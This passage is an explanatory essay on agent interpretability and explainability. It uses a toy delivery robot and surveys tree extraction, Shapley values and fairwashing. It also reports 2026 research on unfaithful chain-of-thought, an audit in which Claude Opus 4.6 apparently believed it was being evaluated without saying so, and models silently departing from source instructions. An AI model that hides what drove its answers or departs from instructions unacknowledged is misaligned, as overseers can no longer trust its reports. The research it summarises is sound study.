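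Interpretability depends on the person as well as the implementation, but it is not entirely subjective. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) accepts that how simple a model must be depends on its user, but follows Lipton in arguing that in extreme cases human limits determine whether a model is interpretable. At one multiplication a second, a person would need almost three hours to work through a network with 10,000 weights, and about a thousand years for one pass through a language model with 32 billion weights.

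How interpretable an agent is to someone can change without any change to the agent. If the network robot's engineer gets better tools or learns more about networks, the robot becomes more interpretable to that engineer, even though its weights and actions stay the same.

### Measuring interpretability

The easiest measure of interpretability to compute is size. Bewley describes a 1995 framework for judging rules extracted from networks, in which comprehensibility can be measured by the number of rules or the number of conditions in each. For a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, the usual measures are depth and the number of endpoints, or leaves. The corridor robot's policy is a tree of depth 1 with two leaves, and the rule robot's is a tree of depth 2 with three leaves. Tracing one decision through a tree of depth 7 takes at most seven questions, but the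 tree can have 128 leaves, so understanding the whole policy may mean reading 128 paths.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable. Size is still only a proxy for understanding, and it can mislead. For example, the rule based on x₇ is very short but conveys almost nothing.

Researchers can test understanding directly by showing people a model and an input and asking for the output. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey to measure simulatability as the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. The survey also tested decomposability, with questions about how the formula would behave as one variable moved through a range. The paper notes that neither measurement has a standard protocol, and an earlier study measured the distance between people's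 estimates and a linear model's actual output.

Such scores need a baseline. Someone who answers "recharge" every time will predict the rule robot correctly in three situations out of four, so a score of 75% could mean no understanding. The test should also include situations whose outcomes people have not seen. Otherwise a customer who has watched the network robot for a month could get full marks from memory.

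Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. The most demanding involve people doing the real task, such as an engineer repairing the robot. Less demanding ones give people a simplified task, as in the survey of formulas. The least demanding use a proxy such as tree depth and involve no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question.

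### The cost of finding which inputs fixed an action

Another measure is how much computation it takes to answer a question about the agent. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, apply this measure to models whose inputs and output are all yes-or-no values, as in the delivery robot. Their central idea is the sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. A low battery is a sufficient reason for the rule robot to recharge, because it recharges whether the corridor is clear or blocked. A high battery is not a sufficient reason to go, because the robot's action then also depends on the corridor.

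The paper compares three classes of model. Free binary decision diagrams generalise decision trees and never test the same input twice along a path. Perceptrons add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Multilayer perceptrons are neural networks made of several layers of such sums.

| Question about the model | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
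| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Are these input values a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

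An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows such an algorithm for any of the other entries, and finding one would prove that P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably even harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems involve counting solutions as well as finding one.

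If the complexity classes differ as theorists expect, all four questions are strictly easier to answer for decision diagrams than for multilayer networks. Perceptrons are easier than multilayer networks on three of the questions and equally hard on counting. Perceptrons are easier than decision diagrams when looking for a small sufficient reason, but harder when counting, so neither is easier overall. The result supports the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, but it doesn't rank every kind of model in a single order.

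The rule robot and the network robot have exactly the same sufficient reasons, because these depend only on which action follows from which inputs. The robots differ in how much computation it takes to find those reasons. With two readings, anyone can check whether a low battery fixes the network's action by running the network twice. If the robot had 20 more yes-or-no sensors, the same check by brute force would take 2²¹ runs, or about two million. A cleverer method might be much faster on a particular network, since the theorems concern the worst case.

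They also concern computers rather than people. A computer can quickly check a sufficient reason in a tree with a million leaves, but nobody could read the tree. An agent is easier to analyse when the analysis takes little computation, but a person still has to understand the answer.

### Building a transparent agent or interpreting an opaque one

A simple model can replace the network robot or help people study it. Bewley, who warns against confusing the two projects, argues that they need different measures of success, building on a 2004 critique by Zhou. Let f_B be the black box, f_W the simple model and h the correct answer. With a loss ℓ that is 0 when two outputs match and 1 when they differ,

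fidelity = 1 − E[ℓ(f_W(x), f_B(x))]

accuracy = 1 − E[ℓ(f_W(x), h(x))].

Whenever the black box makes a mistake, the simple model can either copy it, which raises fidelity, or correct it, which raises accuracy. Agents rarely have a single correct answer for each situation, so Bewley replaces accuracy with the simple model's expected total reward when it acts on its own.

Suppose a network has learned to act like the corridor robot, setting out whenever the corridor is clear. One tree copies the network with 100% fidelity and averages 7.25 points a run. A better tree also checks the battery and averages 8 points, but its fidelity is only 75% because it acts differently from the network when the battery is low and the corridor is clear. The owner should deploy the better tree if the aim is to replace the network. If the network is staying in service, the better tree is a dangerous description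 of it, because it leaves out the network's one fault, which is setting out when the battery is low.

Fidelity also depends on which situations go into the average. In a building where the low-and-clear situation makes up 70% of runs, the better tree's fidelity to the network falls from 75% to 30%. In tasks with many steps, an agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, so a small disagreement can lead the tree and the network into different situations. Fidelity over the situations the network reaches can then differ from fidelity over those the tree reaches. Bewley adds a third option of measuring fidelity only over situations that matter for a particular question.

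### Extracting a decision tree from a trained policy

The best-known method for turning a trained network into a tree is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018 in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works as follows:

1. Train a network by reinforcement learning until it performs well. This network is the teacher.
2. Run the teacher and record the situations it meets and the actions it takes. Fit a decision tree to these records.
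3. Let the tree act, and record the situations that it reaches. Label each one with the action the teacher would have taken, and add it to the records.
4. Give each situation a weight equal to the cost of the worst possible mistake there, V\*(s) − minₐ Q\*(s, a), using the teacher's estimates of these values. Draw a training sample in proportion to the weights.
5. Fit a new tree to the sample and repeat from step 3. At the end, keep the tree that earns the most reward.

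Step 3 matters because a tree trained only on the teacher's situations has no guidance after its first mistake. Step 4 directs the tree's limited size to the decisions with the most at stake. The delivery robot's four situations have weights of 3, 2, 3 and 8, in the order of the payoff table, so half the total weight falls on the low-and-blocked case.

The weights can determine which tree is chosen. Suppose the teacher follows the best policy and the tree may test only one condition. "Go if the battery is high", "go if the corridor is clear" and "always recharge" each agree with the teacher in three situations out of four, so unweighted fidelity doesn't distinguish between them. Their mistakes carry weights of 2, 3 and 3 respectively, so the weighted sample favours the battery rule. That rule also earns the most, as it did for the robot whose chip could check only one reading. It earns half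 a point less per run than the teacher because the tree can test only one condition.

The loss can be much larger in harder tasks. Bewley cites a 2019 experiment by Coppens and colleagues that trained trees to copy an agent in a Mario game. As the trees grew, their average reward levelled off at about 30% below the agent's. Going from depth 6 to depth 7 doubled the size of the tree and brought no improvement.

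In a 2020 study of simulated driving by Bewley and colleagues, the largest trees matched the original policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. If a tree has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of disagreeing with the original on each decision, it has a 63% chance of disagreeing at least once during a drive of 1,000 decisions. This helps explain how an almost perfect copy can crash, but not why a smaller, less faithful tree would do better.

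Extracting rules from a network doesn't always reduce performance. Bewley notes that several researchers found extracted rules that generalised better than the original networks. This is useful for anyone who wants to replace the network, but it also means the rules behave differently from the network on some inputs, so they may mislead anyone using them to find its limits.

A tree is also easier to verify than a network, and verification was a main purpose of VIPER. Bewley reads the 2018 work as using the tree to prove that the network is stable and robust, and doubts that such proofs are valid if the tree and the network encounter different situations. The proofs are better justified when the tree itself is deployed, because they then apply to the agent that is acting.

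Later methods have extended extraction or avoided it. MAVIPER (Milani and colleagues, 2022) adapts VIPER to several agents acting together. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2025) trains a decision tree by reinforcement learning from the start, so no fidelity is lost in copying a teacher. Bewley had pointed out that this is difficult because ordinary trees don't change smoothly as their settings change, and reinforcement learning usually relies on smooth changes.

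### The study of network internals in late 2026

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to understand the computations inside a network, rather than replacing or approximating it from the outside as extraction does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field.

Researchers first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents several unrelated concepts with the same neurons. From 2023, researchers trained additional models to separate the concepts into "features", patterns of activity across many neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how optimism about this approach faded in 2024 and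 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to text with no logical connection to God. Features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

Two leading teams have since moved away from complete understanding as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on immediate problems, with regular checks on whether its methods help. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). That team had focused on understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours safety work likely to be useful immediately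 or within 6 to 18 months.

This is partly because a complete account has proved difficult, but Lindsey also stresses that partial understanding has become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what they write may miss more. Anthropic also has to investigate cases where its models behaved badly, and these cases often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

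In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated when it had not said so, and the researchers checked such findings with independent methods. These checks matter because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

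In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a more optimistic case for complete understanding in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence for superposition. In one famous example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Other neurons have expanded from one idea to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

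In a preliminary audit of the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In the last layer of InceptionV1, almost no neurons were interpretable originally, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

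Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages for language models depend heavily on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity to include. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and doesn't think the work significantly changes the big picture.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, too little to explain the rise. The network is the same one, so the agent became more interpretable without changing. The size of the increase is less certain, because the criteria changed along with the tools.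 The blog post *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, likewise notes that the headline jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

Readable neurons are evidence that a model is decomposable, not that it is simulatable. Nanda also objects that understanding some of what each neuron does does not guarantee a complete picture, because a dangerous plan could depend on a harmless-looking combination of neurons. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups.

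Cammarata answers that each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, so explaining the whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts that matter most. Cammarata calls the strongest form of the claim, that studying neurons directly might be most of what the field needs, "highly speculative". Lindsey's team is taking the opposite approach for now, pursuing partial tools that can catch particular problems. The audit has shown that many parts of a large network have recognisable functions, but nobody has yet used those parts to fully explain how such a network chooses its actions.

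## What it means for an agent to be explainable

People often need much less than a full explanation of how a network chooses its actions. For example, a customer whose parcel is late may want to know why a delivery robot controlled by a network stayed at its charger this morning, and a true answer might be one sentence long.

Explainability is a relation between an action, an account of it and an audience. A good account is faithful, meaning it describes what actually produced the action. It also has to make sense to the audience and answer their question.

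An account is plausible if its audience finds it convincing, but plausible accounts are not always faithful. Most customers would accept "The robot was waiting for a second parcel", but this is false if the robot stayed because of its battery. A printout of every multiplication behind the decision would be completely faithful, but the customer would learn nothing from it.

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that we shouldn't demand strict truth from explanations of opaque models, because nobody can trace the models' decisions to particular causal paths. Scientists often understand things through idealised models that are literally false, and Páez thinks people can understand opaque AI similarly. Some philosophers require only an explanation's central claims to be true, which seems a reasonable standard for explaining a single action.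 "The battery was low" omits almost everything that happened in the network, but it meets this standard if it is right about what the customer asked.

### Mechanisms, reasons and justifications

People use "why" to mean either "how come?" or "what for?". Miller (2017) takes this distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on how people explain things to each other. "Why are planets spherical?" means "how come?", and the answer is a process, while "Why are ball bearings spherical?" means "what for?", and the answer is somebody's purpose.

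A mechanism explanation answers "how come?" with the internal causes of an action. A reason explanation answers "what for?" with the goals and beliefs that made the action sensible. Miller also separates explanations from justifications, which show that a decision was good without necessarily describing how the agent reached it. Here are four accounts of why the network robot recharged when the battery was low and the corridor was clear:

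| Account | Kind | Is it faithful? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "These activations pushed the output for Go below the output for Recharge." | Mechanism explanation | Yes, if someone has traced the calculation |
| "The battery was low. With a high battery it would have gone." | Counterfactual explanation | Yes, if a test confirms it |
| "It wanted to avoid running flat and believed that it might." | Reason explanation | Only if something in the network plays the part of that goal and that belief |
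| "Recharging earns 8 points and going earns 5." | Justification | It is true of the payoffs, but the network may never have compared them |

The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose work Miller draws on heavily, found that people have other ways to explain deliberate actions besides giving the agent's reasons. They may describe the background to those reasons, such as upbringing or personality, or what enabled the action to succeed. For a robot, the background would include its training, such as the fact that its engineers penalised it for letting its battery run flat. Unlike reason explanations, background explanations don't portray the action as rational.

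### Why this rather than that

Miller's most important finding for AI is that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another that they expected. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but not when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either choice.

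Miller reports three kinds of contrast that Van Bouwel and Weber identified. Applied to the robot, they are:

- Why did the robot recharge rather than go?
- Why did this robot recharge while the one upstairs went?
- Why did the robot go yesterday but recharge today?

Suppose the corridor was clear on both days, and the battery was high yesterday and low today. The answer to the last question is the battery, since nothing else changed. Contrastive questions are often easier to answer because the explainer needs to find only the difference between the two cases.

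People also expect one or two selected causes, and they find statistics unsatisfying without a cause. "The robot recharges in three situations out of four" is true, but it wouldn't satisfy the customer. Finally, explanation is social, so a good answer depends on what the listener already believes.

Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that explanation is always contrastive. They think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, with no foil in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben's objection that traditional theories can already handle contrast, so the "contrastive turn" may be unnecessary. The paper still recommends contrastive explanations for AI, because they are simpler to generate than an account of a whole model. This advice still applies if Ruben is right, because the late customer has a foil in mind, even though an engineer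 may want to know every effect the battery reading has inside the network.

### Counterfactuals and Shapley values

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the agent to act differently. To find one for the network robot, an engineer can change one reading at a time and run the network again. With a low battery and a clear corridor, the robot recharges. It still recharges if the engineer changes only the corridor reading, but it goes if the engineer changes only the battery reading. The low battery therefore did make the difference to the network's decision, which nobody had checked when the engineer borrowed the rule robot's explanation for the network.

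When the battery is low and the corridor is blocked, the robot recharges unless both readings change. "The battery was low" is true here too, and a low battery is enough to keep the robot at its charger, but a customer who heard only that would wrongly conclude that a charged robot would have come. Miller summarises a definition by Halpern and Pearl under which a cause is a minimal set of facts whose change would have prevented the event. The cause, according to that summary, is the low battery and the blocked corridor together.

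Shapley attribution gives each input a score instead. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Let the output be 1 for Go and 0 for Recharge. If the four situations are equally likely, the average output is 0.25, because the robot goes in only one of them. The calculation starts from this average, reveals the two readings one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. It then repeats this in the other order, and each reading's score is the mean of its two changes.

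| Situation | Order | Expected output at each stage | Credit to battery | Credit to corridor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low and clear | Battery first | 0.25 → 0 → 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Low and clear | Corridor first | 0.25 → 0.5 → 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Low and blocked | Battery first | 0.25 → 0 → 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Low and blocked | Corridor first | 0.25 → 0 → 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

When the battery is low and the corridor is clear, the battery scores −0.375 and the corridor +0.125. When the battery is low and the corridor is blocked, each scores −0.125. Both pairs add up to −0.25, which is the actual output of 0 minus the average output of 0.25.

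The counterfactual shows the customer what would have had to change for the parcel to arrive, while the Shapley scores show how much each reading moved the decision away from the average. A clear corridor gets +0.125 because it usually favours going, although blocking the corridor would not have changed the decision in this case. In the low-and-blocked situation, the battery has a negative score even though charging it alone would not have changed the decision.

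Shapley scores also depend on the average they are measured against. In the building where the low-and-clear situation makes up 70% of runs and the others 10% each, the robot goes in only 10% of runs. The battery's score in the low-and-clear situation is then about −0.11 instead of −0.375, even though the robot and its decision are the same.

Neither method examines the agent's internal workings. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* classifies SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, as a method that treats a model as a black box and analyses its inputs and outputs. The rule robot and the network robot would therefore get identical scores. The scores accurately reflect which inputs mattered, but not how the network used them.

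### Explaining agents that act over many steps

An agent with several steps ahead of it may choose an action for what comes later, so its immediate inputs explain only part of the choice. Reward decomposition deals with this by splitting the reward into meaningful components and tracking each one into the future. If r = Σ r_c, where c labels the components, then the action value also splits:

Q\*(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), where Q_c(s, a) = r_c(s, a) + E[Q_c(s′, a′)].

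Here a′ is the action with the highest total value in the next situation. To explain why an agent chose a rather than b, one compares Q_c(s, a) with Q_c(s, b) for each component.

In the two-step variant of the delivery task, the corridor stays clear and the battery starts high. Suppose 10 points of the payoff for going are for the parcel, and the rest are for the state of the battery.

| First action, with the best second action | Parcel | Battery | Total |
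| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go, then recharge | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Recharge, then go | 10 | 7 | 17 |

The robot goes first only because recharging earns 8 points when the battery is low and 7 when it is high. Wanting to deliver the parcel is the obvious explanation, but it can't explain the choice because both plans deliver one parcel.

This account is faithful only if the agent chose by comparing such values. The rule robot compares nothing, so the same table would be a justification of its choice rather than a faithful account of it. The method also needs a reward that divides into parts people recognise.

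Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, tried to describe trained agents with readable rules. They recorded what the agents observed and did, translated each observation into features that people had defined in advance, and used a program to search for the shortest set of logical rules that fitted the examples. They tested the approach on a car crossing an intersection, two robots fetching shelves in a simulated warehouse, and a game in which two agents keep an adversary away from a target.

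In the warehouse, one learned rule has a robot turn right if it is carrying a requested shelf and the delivery point is to the east. Another has it move forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. These rules are easy to read, but they describe the robots' behaviour badly. The main measure is the activation rate, the share of the agent's actions that the rules would have produced. Averaged over ten training runs, it rose from around 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end.

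The rates behind this average differ widely between actions. The rate for picking up and putting down shelves rose sharply during training and stayed fairly high in larger, harder warehouses, while the rates for moving and turning barely changed. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movements are harder to capture because they are interchangeable, since three left turns do the same as one right turn. Another reason may be that the features cover shelves, goals and other robots but not the robot's own heading.

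The activation rate is also lenient because it doesn't penalise rules for producing extra actions that the agent didn't take. A rule set that always allowed every action would score 100%. The learning procedure discourages such rules, but the score doesn't detect them. Veronese and colleagues also present their measures as independent of any user, so the results don't show whether the rules would help a warehouse manager.

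### Explanations that convince without being true

Some definitions of a good explanation leave out faithfulness. Falomir and Costa (2021), in *On the Rationality of Explanations in Classification Algorithms*, propose six criteria for a "rational explanation" from a classifier. It should be understandable, use relevant concepts, fit the context, suit the user's background, follow human patterns of reasoning, and include contrasts or counterfactuals. They count any statement as an explanation if the classifier produces it and labels it as one, so a false statement could meet all six criteria.

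They apply the criteria to a program that classified a Renoir painting as Impressionist because of its varied colours and its amounts of blue and grey. They rate this explanation as medium, partly because it doesn't contrast Impressionism with other styles or mention brushwork and subject. But the program uses only colour, so an explanation that mentioned brushwork would have been false, even though it would have met these criteria better.

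Falomir and Costa also give the example of a classifier that identifies a husky by the snow in the photograph. They object to the explanation "it is a husky because it is on a snowy mountain", since snow is not a trait of dogs. But if the classifier relies on snow, the explanation correctly describes a fault in the classifier that its engineers need to know about.

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, built a system to give plausible explanations for an agent's moves in the arcade game Frogger, phrased as a human player would phrase them. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, built a grammar from the 225 explained actions, and trained a network to turn game situations and moves into similar sentences. The network picked the same kind of sentence as the grammar would produce in 69–80% of cases, compared with 17–20% for always choosing the most common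 kind. Ehsan and colleagues state that these rationalisations need not reflect how the agent decided.

The researchers then showed 53 people three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationalisations, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. People found the rationalising robot the most satisfying, and one participant said its comments let them "get into" its mind. People felt they understood the robot's thinking from sentences that the researchers had modelled on what other people had said, so satisfaction is a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful.

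A dishonest owner could exploit this gap. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to find a simple rule list that imitates an unfair model while looking much fairer. Their algorithm searches for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × length,

where disagreement is the share of cases in which the list and the model differ. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get the favourable prediction, and β and λ set how much unfairness and length count. The owner can generate many lists and show an auditor the most convenient one.

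Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on two random forests, which combine many decision trees. One predicted which people in US census data earned more than $50,000, and the other predicted which offenders in Florida would reoffend.

| Data | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rule list | Agreement between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

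The census result is more worrying. An auditor might reject a description that is wrong in a quarter of cases but accept one that agrees with the model in 91% of them, and the remaining 9% is enough to hide more than half of the unfairness. Explanations for individuals were even easier to manipulate. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose comparison groups showed some unfairness. For each woman, the algorithm found a rule list that reached the same decision and appeared completely fair among similar people.

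### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Language models can write fluent explanations of their own behavior. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing, produce a long "thinking" text followed by a shorter answer. If the thinking text included everything that influenced the answer, readers could use it as an explanation.

Researchers test this with much the same method as the battery test. They give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours option B. If the hint changes the answer, the researchers can check whether the model's text mentions the hint.

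Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found lower rates the same year, 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, and hints about what the user believed 53.9% of the time. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of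 harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Young graded the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, some graders agreed with each other barely more often than chance would predict. Grading alone could therefore explain a ten-point difference between two studies, but not a fifty-point one.

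The result also depends on which text people read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 influenced cases by where the hint appeared:

| Thinking text | Final answer | Share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Omits the hint | 55.4% |
| Omits the hint | Mentions the hint | 0.5% |
| Omits the hint | Omits the hint | 11.8% |

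A developer who can read the thinking text would see the hint in about 88% of cases, and a user who sees only the answer would see it in about 33%. The same action can therefore be explainable to one audience and not to another. The 88% is probably too high, because the study looked for keywords, and a text can mention a hint without admitting that the hint decided the answer. Young, who found a similar pattern, concludes that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement. The counts show that the acknowledgement is missing from the answers, but this may not be suppression, since a short answer leaves out most of the thinking text anyway.

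*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the usual tests are poorly suited to language models. One reason is that a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a changed answer may be due to chance rather than the hint. Young reduced this risk by using settings meant to make outputs repeatable. Another problem is that some tests assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The rule robot and the network robot show that this isn't generally true.

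*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a different test. The researchers asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, then ran the edited input to see if it did. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Young, by contrast, found that a model's family and training predicted faithfulness better than its size. The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. A model that can turn a positive film review into a negative one will usually flip its own prediction, and it could do this through skill at the task, without insight into its own workings.

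Models can also depart from their instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models whose outputs should have stayed faithful to a source but did not. In 65.1% of its reasoning texts, a Claude Sonnet model argued for the departure, for example by calling the source misinformation. GPT-4o most often discussed the structure of the document and never mentioned the departure. The paper counts both as failures because neither model did the task. They differ as explanations, though, since readers can learn from Claude's argument that it overrode the source, and see a possible reason, but can't tell from GPT-4o's text that it departed from the source at all.

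### Explaining a long run of tool calls

Many agents now work through dozens of steps in which a language model plans, calls tools such as search engines or databases, and stores the results. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* argues that methods for explaining single outputs are inadequate for these agents, because a small early error can affect every later step that depends on it. It calls for tracing the whole system, from how the agent forms its goals to how someone evaluates the outcome.

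Suppose a language model manages the delivery robot. At step 3 it misreads a log and stores "battery high", and at step 40 it sends the robot out on a low battery. One explanation of step 40 is that the stored record showed a high battery. This explanation is faithful, but it leaves out the misreading at step 3, which the engineer needs to find. To trace the error, the engineer needs a record of what the model read, wrote and passed on at each step. The model's own summary of the run may leave out these details.

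Counterfactual tests also require many reruns when a run is long. Changing one step at a time in a run of 50 steps takes 50 reruns, and if no single change alters the outcome, as with the low battery and the blocked corridor, testing every pair takes another 1,225. Each test may need several repeats, because the agent might act differently even if nothing has changed.

The foil also changes, because someone who questions a plan is usually comparing it with another plan that they expected (*Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, 2024). The book's approach, model reconciliation, is to find where the person's model of the task differs from the agent's and explain only what the person is missing. If the customer believes that the robot sets out whenever the corridor is clear, the missing fact is that it also needs a high battery. That fact can explain a whole morning of recharging, which a list of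 50 tool calls would not.

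## How an agent can have one property without the others

A customer can get a true explanation of a late parcel even if the robot chose badly and nobody understands its network. This is possible because rationality, interpretability and explainability depend on different things:

- Output rationality depends on the agent's actions and the stated objective.
- Interpretability depends on the implementation and the person trying to understand it.
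- Explainability depends on the action, the account someone gives of it, and the audience. The implementation matters here too, because a faithful account has to match what produced the action.

Replacing the rule robot's single line of code with the network robot's weights leaves its average at 8 points a run but makes the robot much harder to understand. The robot may also be less explainable until someone tests which reading decides its actions.

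The argument also works if we change the objective instead of the robots. If every trip were worth four more points, the rule robot would average 9 points and the corridor robot 9.25, so the corridor robot would become the better one. Both robots' rules would be as easy to read as before, and every true explanation of their actions would still be true.

### The eight combinations

The properties are fully independent only if every combination is possible. All three are matters of degree, so "yes" in this table means "to a high degree" and "no" means "to a low degree".

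| Rational | Interpretable | Explainable | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The rule robot |
| Yes | Yes | No | A robot that flips a coin to choose between two equally good chargers |
| Yes | No | Yes | The network robot, after an engineer has tested which reading decided its action |
| Yes | No | No | A chess endgame tablebase, for a player who wants to know why a move is right |
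| No | Yes | Yes | The corridor robot |
| No | Yes | No | A robot that flips a coin to choose between Go and Recharge |
| No | No | Yes | A network that ignores the battery, after an engineer has tested it |
| No | No | No | A badly trained network that steers by camera, whose mistakes nobody can trace |

The corridor robot shows that transparency doesn't make an agent good, since its readable rule still sends it out on a low battery.

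An engineer can explain a poor network's mistakes just as faithfully. Suppose a network trained in the hall full of chargers sets out with a low battery. If changing the battery reading makes no difference but changing the corridor reading makes it recharge instead, the engineer can truthfully say that it went because the corridor was clear, without understanding any of its weights.

This test is easy because there are only two readings. If the network steers by a camera with a million pixels, changing one pixel at a time may never change its action, and there are about 500 billion pairs to try next. The "no" for explainability in the last row describes what people can currently explain about that network, and it could change if better methods find the cause.

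### Perfect chess that players cannot follow

An endgame tablebase lists every possible chess position with a given small set of pieces and the result of perfect play from each. A program that uses it looks up the positions its legal moves lead to and picks the move with the best result.

*How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) recounts how the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained the construction of one of the first tablebases in the early 1980s. The computer lists every legal position and marks those where a player is already checkmated with a 0. It marks with a 1 the positions from which a player can give checkmate in one move, then marks with a 2 the positions where every available move leads to a 1. It continues until it can mark no more positions, and most of those left over are draws. This method guarantees correct moves without using any ideas about strategy.

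Thompson's table covered king and queen against king and rook, which strong players thought was easy to win. Walter Browne, a US champion, failed to win within 50 moves from a position that the table shows can be won in 31. The world champions Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov also failed, though they tried hurriedly in a press room. A player can fail to beat a perfect defence and still understand it, but Friedel, who co-founded the chess company ChessBase, calls the play in larger endings "completely incomprehensible".

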